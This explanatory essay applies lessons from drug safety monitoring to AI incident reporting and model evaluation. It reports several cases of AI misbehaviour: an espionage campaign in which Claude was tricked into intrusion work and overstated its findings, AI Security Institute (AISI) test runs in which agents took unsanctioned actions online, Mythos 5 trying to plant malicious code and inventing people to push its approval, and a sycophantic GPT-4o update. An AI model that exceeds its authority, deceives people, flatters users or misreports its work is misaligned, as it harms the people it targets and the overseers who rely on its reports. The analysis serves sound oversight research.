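In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected people using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking.

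By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. It told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm and split the attacks into tasks that each looked innocent. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding flaws and sorting stolen data. Anthropic said that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The company banned the accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

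Many security experts doubted parts of this story. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the digital traces that would help others look for the same intruders, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another researcher quoted there called the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a push for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic corrected its announcement a day later. It had written that there were thousands of requests per second, but meant thousands in total, often several per second.

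Anthropic's account says that the attackers lied to Claude, connected it mostly to standard open-source tools and wrote software to coordinate the work. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can, but the methods Anthropic describes don't require any special ability. The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

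In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa raises the harder objection that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. This is a question about uplift, which readers can't judge from Anthropic's report because nobody knows how the same group would have done against the same targets without Claude. Other experts told Live Science that the campaign was worrying even if Anthropic had overstated the model's autonomy.

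If the basic facts are right, the case shows that the success rate per target is a poor measure of the danger. A handful of intrusions out of about 30 is a modest rate, but the group could use the same software against one organisation after another. Anthropic had expected the underlying ability, since its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but it learned about this particular use only by monitoring its customers' activity. It could do that because the attackers were working on its servers, and it couldn't have done so if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

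### Searchers who report what they find

Some of the people who look for dangerous uses are researchers who don't want to exploit them. If they report a discovery to the developer first, releasing a model to many people may make it safer. The drug equivalent is weaker because a patient has already suffered the reaction by the time a doctor reports it, though the report may protect later patients.

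The benefit depends on whether researchers or attackers find a dangerous use first, and on how fast the developer blocks it. Suppose that outsiders make 1,000 attempts a day to find a particular dangerous use, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that researchers make 900 of these attempts and attackers make the other 100. Researchers will find it first nine times out of ten. If the developer then takes ten days to block it, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding it in the meantime. Including the cases where attackers find it first, they would be able to use it before the developer blocked it about 19% of the time, compared with 10% with an immediate block.

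Researchers and attackers differ in where they look for dangerous uses and how well they search. An attacker can try a method against a company's live network, which a researcher can't legally do without permission. Safeguards may also stop an honest researcher sooner than someone willing to use stolen accounts.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice things developers miss. OpenAI says feedback from outside reviewers changed its final procedure for the worst-case tests of gpt-oss. After METR asked for extra checks on one biology test, OpenAI fixed problems that had made models look better than they were and reran all the models. But OpenAI had invited these reviewers before release and shown them confidential material. Their work is better evidence that outside criticism helps than that strangers will find a dangerous use before attackers do.

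The calculation also assumes that the developer still controls the model and can therefore repair it. If the model is open-weight, a researcher can only warn potential victims and other developers.

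## Base rates in drug monitoring and in AI incident reporting

A report that a drug or a model has done harm shows that such harm can happen, but not how often. The base rate is how often an event happens in a defined population over a defined time. Its numerator is the number of events, and its denominator is the exposure (the number of people, uses or hours over which the events were counted).

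Drug regulators often have poor data on base rates, but they have found ways to learn something useful from it. Whether their methods would work for AI depends a good deal on the harm. Some AI harms have no base rates, but for others, developers have more complete figures than drug companies do.

### From reports to a signal

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports and records of a drug's harms after it goes on sale. Much of it starts with spontaneous reports, and the FDA receives more than two million of these a year. A single report is weak evidence, so analysts look for events that make up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug. They sort every report in the database into one of four cells.

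| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

If liver failure is mentioned in 20 of the 1,000 reports on a drug (2%) and in 500 of the 100,000 reports on all other drugs (0.5%), the ratio of the two shares is 4.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft for consultation, also gives a confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

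s = √[1/a + 1/c − 1/(a + b) − 1/(c + d)]

and the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96s) to the ratio multiplied by it. In the example s is about 0.23, so the interval is 2.6 to 6.2. Under one of the agency's rules, a drug and an event need a closer look if the lower end of the interval is at least 1 and there are at least three cases.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied the ratio to British reports from 1996 to 1998 for 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting. A signal required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. The method produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and another 13% probably came from the disease being treated, which left 17%, or about 80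 signals, to investigate.

### Why a ratio of 4 is not a rate

Those four cells don't show how many people took the drug. The 20 reports of liver failure might come from 10,000 patients or 10 million. The FDA states on its public dashboard that people can't use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs. It also says that the database contains many duplicates and that a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event.

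The ratio doesn't require exposure figures because it uses the drug's other reports instead. This works surprisingly well despite under-reporting, which is severe for most drugs. If doctors report only 5% of each kind of reaction to a drug, a and a + b shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. The ratio becomes misleading when people report some events more readily than others, or when the drug's other reports change. In every row of the table below, the drug's true risk of liver failure is the same.

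| What changes | Liver failure reports, this drug | Liver failure reports, all others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 4.0 |
| Doctors report every event on the drug twice as often | 40 of 2,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 4.0 |
| A news story triples reports of liver failure on the drug | 60 of 1,040 | 500 of 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Patients send in 3,000 extra reports of headache on the drug | 20 of 4,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 1.0 |
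| Another drug adds 1,500 reports, all of liver failure | 20 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 101,500 | 1.0 |

The last two rows are the worrying ones because a real signal disappears in them. The European Medicines Agency therefore says that the absence of a signal doesn't rule out a link between a drug and an event. It prefers the term "signal of disproportionate reporting" for the calculation's result, because that result may reflect only people's reporting habits.

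Analysts can do somewhat better by choosing which reports to compare with. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* recommends using the database for a case-control study, in which researchers compare people who had the event with suitable people who didn't. The corresponding ratio, (a/b) / (c/d), is 4.06 in the example. The number hardly changes, but analysts have to think about which reports belong in the comparison.

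### What exposure figures add

The simplest improvement is to divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions. In England in 2019, apixaban had 643 reports of serious or fatal reactions, more than any other oral blood thinner. But doctors also prescribed it often, and *Prescribing trends of oral anticoagulants in England over the last decade* found that its reports per 100,000 items prescribed were similar to those for rivaroxaban, another blood thinner. Edoxaban had slightly fewer reports than the older drug warfarin, 201 against 215, but eight times as many per item prescribed.

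Even that eightfold difference is only a difference in reports. Doctors have long known that warfarin causes bleeding, and may not bother to report another case. The FDA faced this problem with dabigatran (sold as Pradaxa), which it approved in October 2010 and which soon drew many reports of bleeding. FDA (2012) called it misleading to compare the number of reports for the two drugs. The agency turned to Mini-Sentinel, a pilot database of insurance records that covered both the bleeds and the patients taking each drug, so the agency could calculate rates. Bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

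That result seemed to clear dabigatran, but the FDA hadn't adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age. FDA (2014) adjusted for many such differences in a study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over. This time dabigatran had the higher rate of major gut bleeding, with 34.2 bleeds per 1,000 person-years against 26.5 on warfarin. The adjusted risk was 1.28 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 1.44. For bleeding in the brain, dabigatran's risk was only about a third of warfarin's. Knowing how many patients took each drug had corrected the impression that the reports gave, but the FDA also had to account for differences between those patients to compare the drugs' risks.

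The full Sentinel system grew out of that pilot. By April 2024 it held over 1.3 billion person-years of data, and 128.7 million enrolled people were still adding to it, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Most of the data are insurance claims, which record what pharmacies dispensed and what hospitals billed for. The FDA can use them to count how many people started a drug and how many of those were later admitted with a given condition, without waiting for a doctor to suspect a link.

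The FDA often uses Sentinel to follow up suspicions that arose elsewhere. One such suspicion came from a single published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often they had the same reaction, and changed the drugs' labels. Rates can also justify relaxing a rule. The FDA dropped a special safety programme for the bowel drug alosetron partly because the rate of a feared complication in Sentinel data was no higher than the label stated.

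Searching Sentinel for new harms has been less productive so far. Two such searches had produced statistically significant alerts by the end of 2024, and the FDA closed both after an initial review. Claims data lack clinical detail, so the agency also needs medical records to answer some questions.

### What the AI systems collect

These methods need agreed codes, so that everyone files the same event under the same name. They also need comparison products in the same database, a known exposure, and a known background rate, which is how often the event would happen without the product. The main sources of AI incident reports as of late 2026 are described below.

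| Source | What it collects | From whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms involving any AI system | Anyone may submit, mostly press reports; editors decide | Every accepted entry |
| OECD's incident monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Software that gathers news articles | Entries and trends |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models | Developers; the public may also report | Yearly anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 |
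| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Their providers | Nothing that the article requires |
| Developers' misuse reports | Cases the developer has caught | The developer's own monitoring | The cases it selects |

Under SB 53, developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). But few things count as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its parameters. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly staff analysis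 of the bill. The National Law Review reports that the law also covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the only category that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

Members of the public can report too, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* page, but outsiders won't see the individual reports. The section of the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts them from California's Public Records Act. By contrast, anyone can search the FDA's dashboard by drug and reaction.

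Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A code of practice that several large developers have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. As in California, the company itself must report to an official.

Developers' misuse reports describe individual cases in the most detail, such as the September 2026 case of the simulation with targets in Taiwan. They resemble case reports in medical journals. A reader learns that something happened and how, but not how many similar cases the company missed or left out.

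### Testing the four requirements

AI incident reporting has no equivalent to MedDRA, the medical dictionary that drug regulators share. California's SB 53 counts certain deceptive behaviour as an incident even if nobody is hurt. EU law counts serious infringements of fundamental rights, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The public databases use their own schemes. Adding up incidents from all these sources would mix different kinds of events and probably count some more than once. A shared dictionary would help, though a code can also hide an event, as "emotional lability" did in Study 329.

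Other AI products can serve as comparisons, so one could already calculate a reporting ratio from a public incident database. If 40 of 200 entries on one chatbot concerned self-harm, against 50 of 1,000 on all other AI products, the ratio would be 4, as with the imaginary liver drug. The ratio might be high because the chatbot responds badly to people in distress. It might also be high because a lawsuit drew reporters to the subject, or because the other products are mostly image generators and driving software, which people don't confide in. The ratio would still be a fair reason to look at the chatbot's transcripts, and a drug regulator would likewise treat it only as a reason to investigate.

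The public AI incident reporting systems don't collect data on how much the models are used. California would need that data to turn a yearly total of incidents into a rate, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to include it in their incident reports. A doubling of incidents could therefore mean that models had become more dangerous, that twice as many people were using them, or that developers had become more conscientious about reporting.

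Even with perfect records of AI use, the background rate would be a problem, because criminals sent fraudulent emails and broke into networks before they had language models. Measuring how much AI adds would require comparing attacks by criminals who use models with attacks by similar criminals who don't, but criminals don't enrol in a database that would let researchers identify the two groups. Researchers using Sentinel can at least find people with the same illness who take a different drug.

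*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It treats the law as a first step in generating evidence about AI risks, and notes that New York and Illinois have drawn on SB 53 for similar frameworks.

### What developers can count

The developer of a hosted AI service already holds much of the data regulators would want about common behaviour. A drug company knows how many boxes it has shipped, but not whether patients took the drug, and it learns what happened to them only if someone reports it. An AI company runs the model on its own servers, so it knows how many people use it each week and can search the conversations it retains for a particular kind of event.

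OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is an example of what this allows. In October 2025 the company estimated the share of weekly users, and of messages, that showed possible signs of three kinds of distress, and how far an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its own standards. The last column below is calculated from the scores that OpenAI's automatic graders gave the old and new versions on sets of difficult conversations.

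| | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in inadequate responses, live traffic | Fall on difficult test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

These percentages are tiny, but they represent many people because the user base is so large. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplies 0.07% by the 800 million weekly users Altman had claimed and gets about 560,000 people. The same calculation for suicidal planning gives 1.2 million.

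These are proper base rates, with a numerator, a denominator and a period, but they may be inaccurate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose that 100 of a million messages (0.01%) really show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 messages, of which 8% are genuine, so a company that simply counted flags would overstate the rate about elevenfold. Human reviewers don't fully agree either. Clinicians who rated the model's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

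The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people are suicidal whether or not they use a chatbot, and they may turn to one for that reason. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know the rate among similar people who don't use it and what happened to its users after their chats ended. Sentinel has the opposite gap, since it has a record of the hospital admission but not of the moment when the patient took the drug.

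The results on OpenAI's responses are also less informative than they look, because the company published the size of the fall in inadequate responses but not the rate before or after. A 65% cut could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The test scores don't provide these rates, since OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to go wrong and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In two of the three areas, the tests also showed a larger improvement than live use did.

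All of this depends on what one company decided to count and publish. An outside body couldn't have produced the figures from the reports it receives. OpenAI says that later measurements may not be comparable with these, and each new version of a model also interrupts the series.

### Where nobody has the figures

Deliberate misuse is harder to count than distress, even on the developer's own servers, because a person in crisis usually isn't trying to get past the detector. Users who disguise their requests, as the GTG-1002 hackers did, are the most likely to be missing from a developer's count. Doctors also under-report drug reactions, but usually because they are busy or unaware of them, whereas some people who misuse a model try to avoid detection. A rise in a company's count of banned accounts may mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved.

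Nobody knows how much open-weight models are used or how many incidents they contribute to. The publisher may know how many times people downloaded the files from a particular site, but one download can serve one person or a whole company, and people share copies. The publisher also has no logs of what the model did on other people's machines. Even when an attack comes to light, the victim may not be able to tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one, whereas a report of a drug reaction includes the name of a suspected drug.

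The rate of catastrophic misuse is hard to estimate because there are too few events, and better records wouldn't change that. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate, the rule of three applies with years in place of patients, so t years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 3/t per year. Four such years would still be consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 per year. Lowering the limit to one catastrophe per century would take 300 years without one, with much the same models in use throughout.

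The reporting ratio does no better, because both published rules require at least three cases before a signal counts. Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, three cases would mean more than 150 deaths, or $3 billion in damage, before a signal counted. Waiting for a third engineered epidemic would be absurd, but regulators accept a similar delay for drugs because the early cases are usually few and the drug is helping other patients in the meantime.

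One can count the events that come before a catastrophe sooner than catastrophes themselves. These include failed attempts and cases where a model does something dangerous and a person happens to stop it. Drug regulators also use early warnings, such as a rise in liver enzymes that precedes liver failure. They trust this sign because they have seen enough patients with raised enzymes go on to develop liver failure.

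### Ten runs out of 122

In late July 2026, AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

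| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These data are far better than those from most spontaneous reporting. AISI knows the exposure exactly and has seven products to compare. After an alert led staff to the first case, they searched all 122 runs using software and expert reading. It is still uncertain what to count, because there were 19 actions in 10 runs, but AISI says they arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

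The European Medicines Agency faces a similar problem when one patient has several reactions. It counts patients' cases rather than reactions because the statistics assume that the items are independent. The equivalent for AISI would be to count runs, but the runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. If the runs are treated as independent, 10 out of 122 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%, but an interval that accounts for the dependence must be wider.

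More basically, the interval, however wide, describes only runs like these. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left the internet open. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. If ordinary sessions went wrong as often, a service running a million agent sessions a day would have about 82,000 such cases daily, and the victims would very likely have noticed.

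The rate in use is an average over all the conditions in which people use the model:

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is the rate under one set of conditions and each w is the share of use that happens under them. AISI measured one r. If one session in 100,000 resembled its test, those sessions would contribute about 0.8 cases per million, and the total would still depend on every other term. A drug trial has the same gap in principle, but most patients take roughly the dose that was tested, so the trial's r carries most of the weight. AISI's test was more like a heart-rhythm study at three or four times the normal dose, which nobody reads as the rate at which patients will collapse.

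The model may have thought it was all a simulation, which might be a reason to discount the result further, but the evidence is mixed. In reasoning quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent considered it more likely that GitHub, where it was posting code, was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to see how the model reasons. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. A model that can convince itself that real people are simulated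 might do so outside a test as well, so the belief is a poor reason to assume that the rate in use is zero.

iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations. That is a much larger denominator, but those runs were also tests. SB 53 probably would not have required anyone to report the July incident either, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived a stranger on the internet, not its developer. AISI published the account voluntarily.

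The 8% may be a better guide to what happens inside laboratories than to public use. AISI says that the open internet access and disabled filters it chose had been common practice in frontier evaluations, and it warns of agents that exceed their authority in internal research. Figures are missing for how many runs of that kind take place and how many of them anyone has read afterwards. However, large developers must send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Like the incident reports, those summaries are exempt from the Public Records Act.

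## Evidence about a product that keeps changing

Patients usually take the same drug that researchers tested years earlier. AI developers, however, release new models every few months and sometimes change a model without announcing it, so a test result may soon describe a version that few people use.

### Why evidence about a drug accumulates

Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so researchers could compare Merck's two trials even though they had different patients and ended years apart. After the drug left the market, other teams could still search old health records for heart attacks. The records of Study 329 were about 20 years old when outsiders reanalysed them, but they still applied to the paroxetine tablets doctors were then prescribing.

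A drug's molecule stays the same, so each new patient adds to what researchers learned from earlier ones. Suppose that ten trials of a drug each include 3,000 patients, and none of the patients has liver failure. All 30,000 count toward the estimate, so the rule of three puts the rate below 1 in 10,000.

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get a model to break into a practice network, then do the same with each of the nine models that successively replace it. All 30,000 attempts fail, but only the last 3,000 involved the current model, so its success rate on similar attempts could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To use the other 27,000, the testers would have to know that the current model is no better at the task than its predecessors, which is what they were trying to find out.

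Drug evidence can go out of date too. An antibiotic that worked well in a trial 30 years ago may fail today because bacteria have become resistant to it, but it will harm the liver about as often as it did then.

### When a new model takes over

AI changes in at least three ways. A developer can release a new model or update an existing one without changing its name. A model can also stay the same while its users get better tools or more computing power.

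When a new model comes out, old results remain true of the old model, which some people may go on using, but readers want to know about the new one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long models stay in the lead on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, which is shorter than the eight weeks that patients in Study 329 took their tablets.

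Some of these changes were tiny, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against GPT-5's 150.0. A gap that small gave little reason to discard good test results for GPT-5. But by April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3, and its confidence interval (158.4 to 170.3) was entirely above GPT-5's (147.3 to 156.3). Test results for GPT-5 were then less than nine months old and described a clearly weaker model.

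If an old model could do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably can too, though a model can improve in general and get worse at a particular task. Newer models also aren't always more capable. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from March 2026, scored 146.5, below GPT-5 from August 2025. An old model's failure is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor than its success, because the successor may have gained the missing ability.

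### Papers about yesterday's models

Developers test their newest models before release, so their results start out current. Academic papers mostly cover models that were already behind the newest ones when researchers tested them.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in research papers were behind the best models publicly available. They searched a large research index and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They then used an AI model to pick out, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task, for instance in medicine, law or programming. For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using scores on Epoch AI's index.

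The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, about eight points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. But only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

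| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days (the main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption, using only the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |

So the typical paper tested an outdated model, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The last row avoids guesswork, though researchers who record a date may also choose more carefully which model they test. The first row is roughly the gap on the day a paper is published. Many papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as the old GPT-3.5. A more generous reading lowers the main figure to 9.01.

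In the main analysis, the gap also grew by about four points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that sceptics were deliberately choosing weak models. Papers with negative conclusions about AI had not tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

Old results would do less harm if readers could see which models and settings they apply to. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they reviewed drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts said whether it was switched on. The two researchers didn't rerun any of the tests on newer models, so the conclusions may still be correct.

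These papers are mostly about ordinary uses, so their figures don't measure how out of date dangerous capability evaluations are. But the same problem affects slow research on dangerous capabilities, including Active Site's laboratory trial.

### The update to GPT-4o

Readers can at least tell from a new name that old results may not apply. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, but kept the name. The company expected the difference to be subtle and did not announce the change in advance.

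The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy.

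OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide whether to release an update measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

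Anyone who tested GPT-4o that Wednesday and again on Saturday could have got different answers from a model with the same name. If a drug company changed its tablets in this way, it would be selling a different drug under the old label.

OpenAI caught the problem quickly because flattery shows in ordinary conversation, as a rash shows on a patient's skin. If the update had made GPT-4o better at planning a cyberattack, two days of user feedback would probably not have revealed it. OpenAI says it checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons when a model is "potentially frontier", so a routine update might not get those checks.

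An update to a model's personality seems unlikely to teach it much about breaking into networks. The update could more easily weaken the model's refusals, because developers train refusals and adjust tone at the same late stage. OpenAI's experience shows that training for one purpose can undo something the company meant to keep. Old results about safeguards are therefore probably less reliable after a small update than old results about capabilities.

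Testers can avoid some of this confusion by naming the exact version. Developers often give programmers access to dated versions, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" on Epoch AI's list. People using the ChatGPT app during the April update got whichever version OpenAI was running.

### The same model with better tools

If nobody changes the model, a past success on a task remains just as strong as evidence that the model can do it, but a past failure becomes weaker evidence that it can't as people find better ways to elicit its capabilities.

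*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains" and divides them into gains from more computing, from added systems such as scaffolds, and from restricted assets. More computing improves results on many tasks, as AISI's experiments with token budgets showed, and can let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one. *Position* cites a case in which a new way of combining a model's answers brought a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Testers who had cleared the small model for release based on its usual scores would have underestimated what it could do.

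Their main example of added systems is Google's Big Sleep, which connected a model to tools for reading and debugging code. It was the first AI agent to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Other groups have since built systems that search for flaws automatically.

A developer can't test what its model would do with restricted assets, which are things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues point to research in which specialised data improved a model as much as using a thousand times the training compute would have. They admit that the effect of secret data is very hard to estimate, and few people hold such data anyway.

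Goemans and colleagues argue that better methods let more people reach dangerous results, even if the best results still come from the best models. They concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which supports the objection that the model still sets the limit and no scaffold will turn a weak model into a strong one. Older models are also a concern because the knowledge needed to make a particular weapon doesn't increase when better models come out. An old model that used to fall short might provide enough help once people have better tools for it.

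The 11 authors, nine of whom worked at Google DeepMind, want governments to look beyond model developers to cloud companies and firms that build on models. This would suit a developer like Google DeepMind, though the authors say such measures should add to model testing, not replace it. They also want developers to watch public code and benchmark results for new techniques and retest released models when one appears. A model's failure to show a dangerous capability in an old test may therefore stop being good evidence once outsiders discover a new technique.

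Goemans and colleagues also mention that models could keep learning while people use them. Current models mostly don't do this. If they did, two customers who started with the same model could end up with different ones, and a test of either would be only a rough guide to the other.

### Biosimilars, influenza vaccines and medical software

Some medical products change as well, and regulators have worked out when a maker can rely on old evidence.

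A biologic is a large, complex medicine, such as an antibody, that companies produce in living cells. Competitors can't copy it exactly, so they make biosimilars. JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development* gives the legal definition of a biosimilar as a product highly similar to the approved one, with no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency. Companies have traditionally had to show this with clinical studies. In an October 2025 draft, the FDA proposed relying on laboratory comparisons instead of trials that compare efficacy (Jones Day's *FDA Proposes to Remove Comparative Efficacy Studies to Accelerate Biosimilar Development*, 2025). According to Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025), this would apply only if the product is highly purified, laboratory tests can characterise it well, and it is feasible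 to study how the body absorbs and clears it.

The reasoning is that a trial adds little when laboratory tests have already answered the question. In Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that the FDA should match the evidence it demands to the uncertainty that remains. Little may remain for a good biosimilar, but a great deal remains for an Alzheimer's drug that works in a way nobody has tried in people. (Niazi develops biological drugs, so he has an interest in lighter requirements.)

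A developer can compare two models more exactly than any chemist can compare two antibodies, because it can check every parameter. But nobody can reliably predict from the differences what the new model will be able to do. Developers therefore have to compare how the models behave, and they can test only a sample of the tasks people might give the models.

Influenza vaccines change more often than biologics. Manufacturers replace some of the virus strains in most years to keep up with the viruses in circulation. Regulators don't normally require a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness if the manufacturer keeps to its approved process. They rely on decades of experience in which changing the strains rarely affected safety. But protection depends on how well the new strains match that winter's viruses, so researchers estimate it again each season.

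An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer rely on the safety record of its training process for each new model. But a new model may come from a changed process and have new abilities, whereas a new strain changes one component of a familiar vaccine. OpenAI used an established process for the GPT-4o update, and the combination of changes still went wrong.

The closest precedent is the FDA's treatment of medical devices that contain AI, such as software that reads scans. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker normally has to apply to the FDA again if a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can include in its application a plan that describes the changes it intends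 to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application for each.

The FDA Group, a consultancy, notes that the maker must set the pass marks in advance. The maker can't use the plan to add a new group of patients. An FDA draft quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says changes must keep the device within its intended use. So a company could plan to retrain its scan reader on images from more hospitals and release the new version if it found at least as many tumours as before, with no more false alarms, but it couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing children with software approved for adults.

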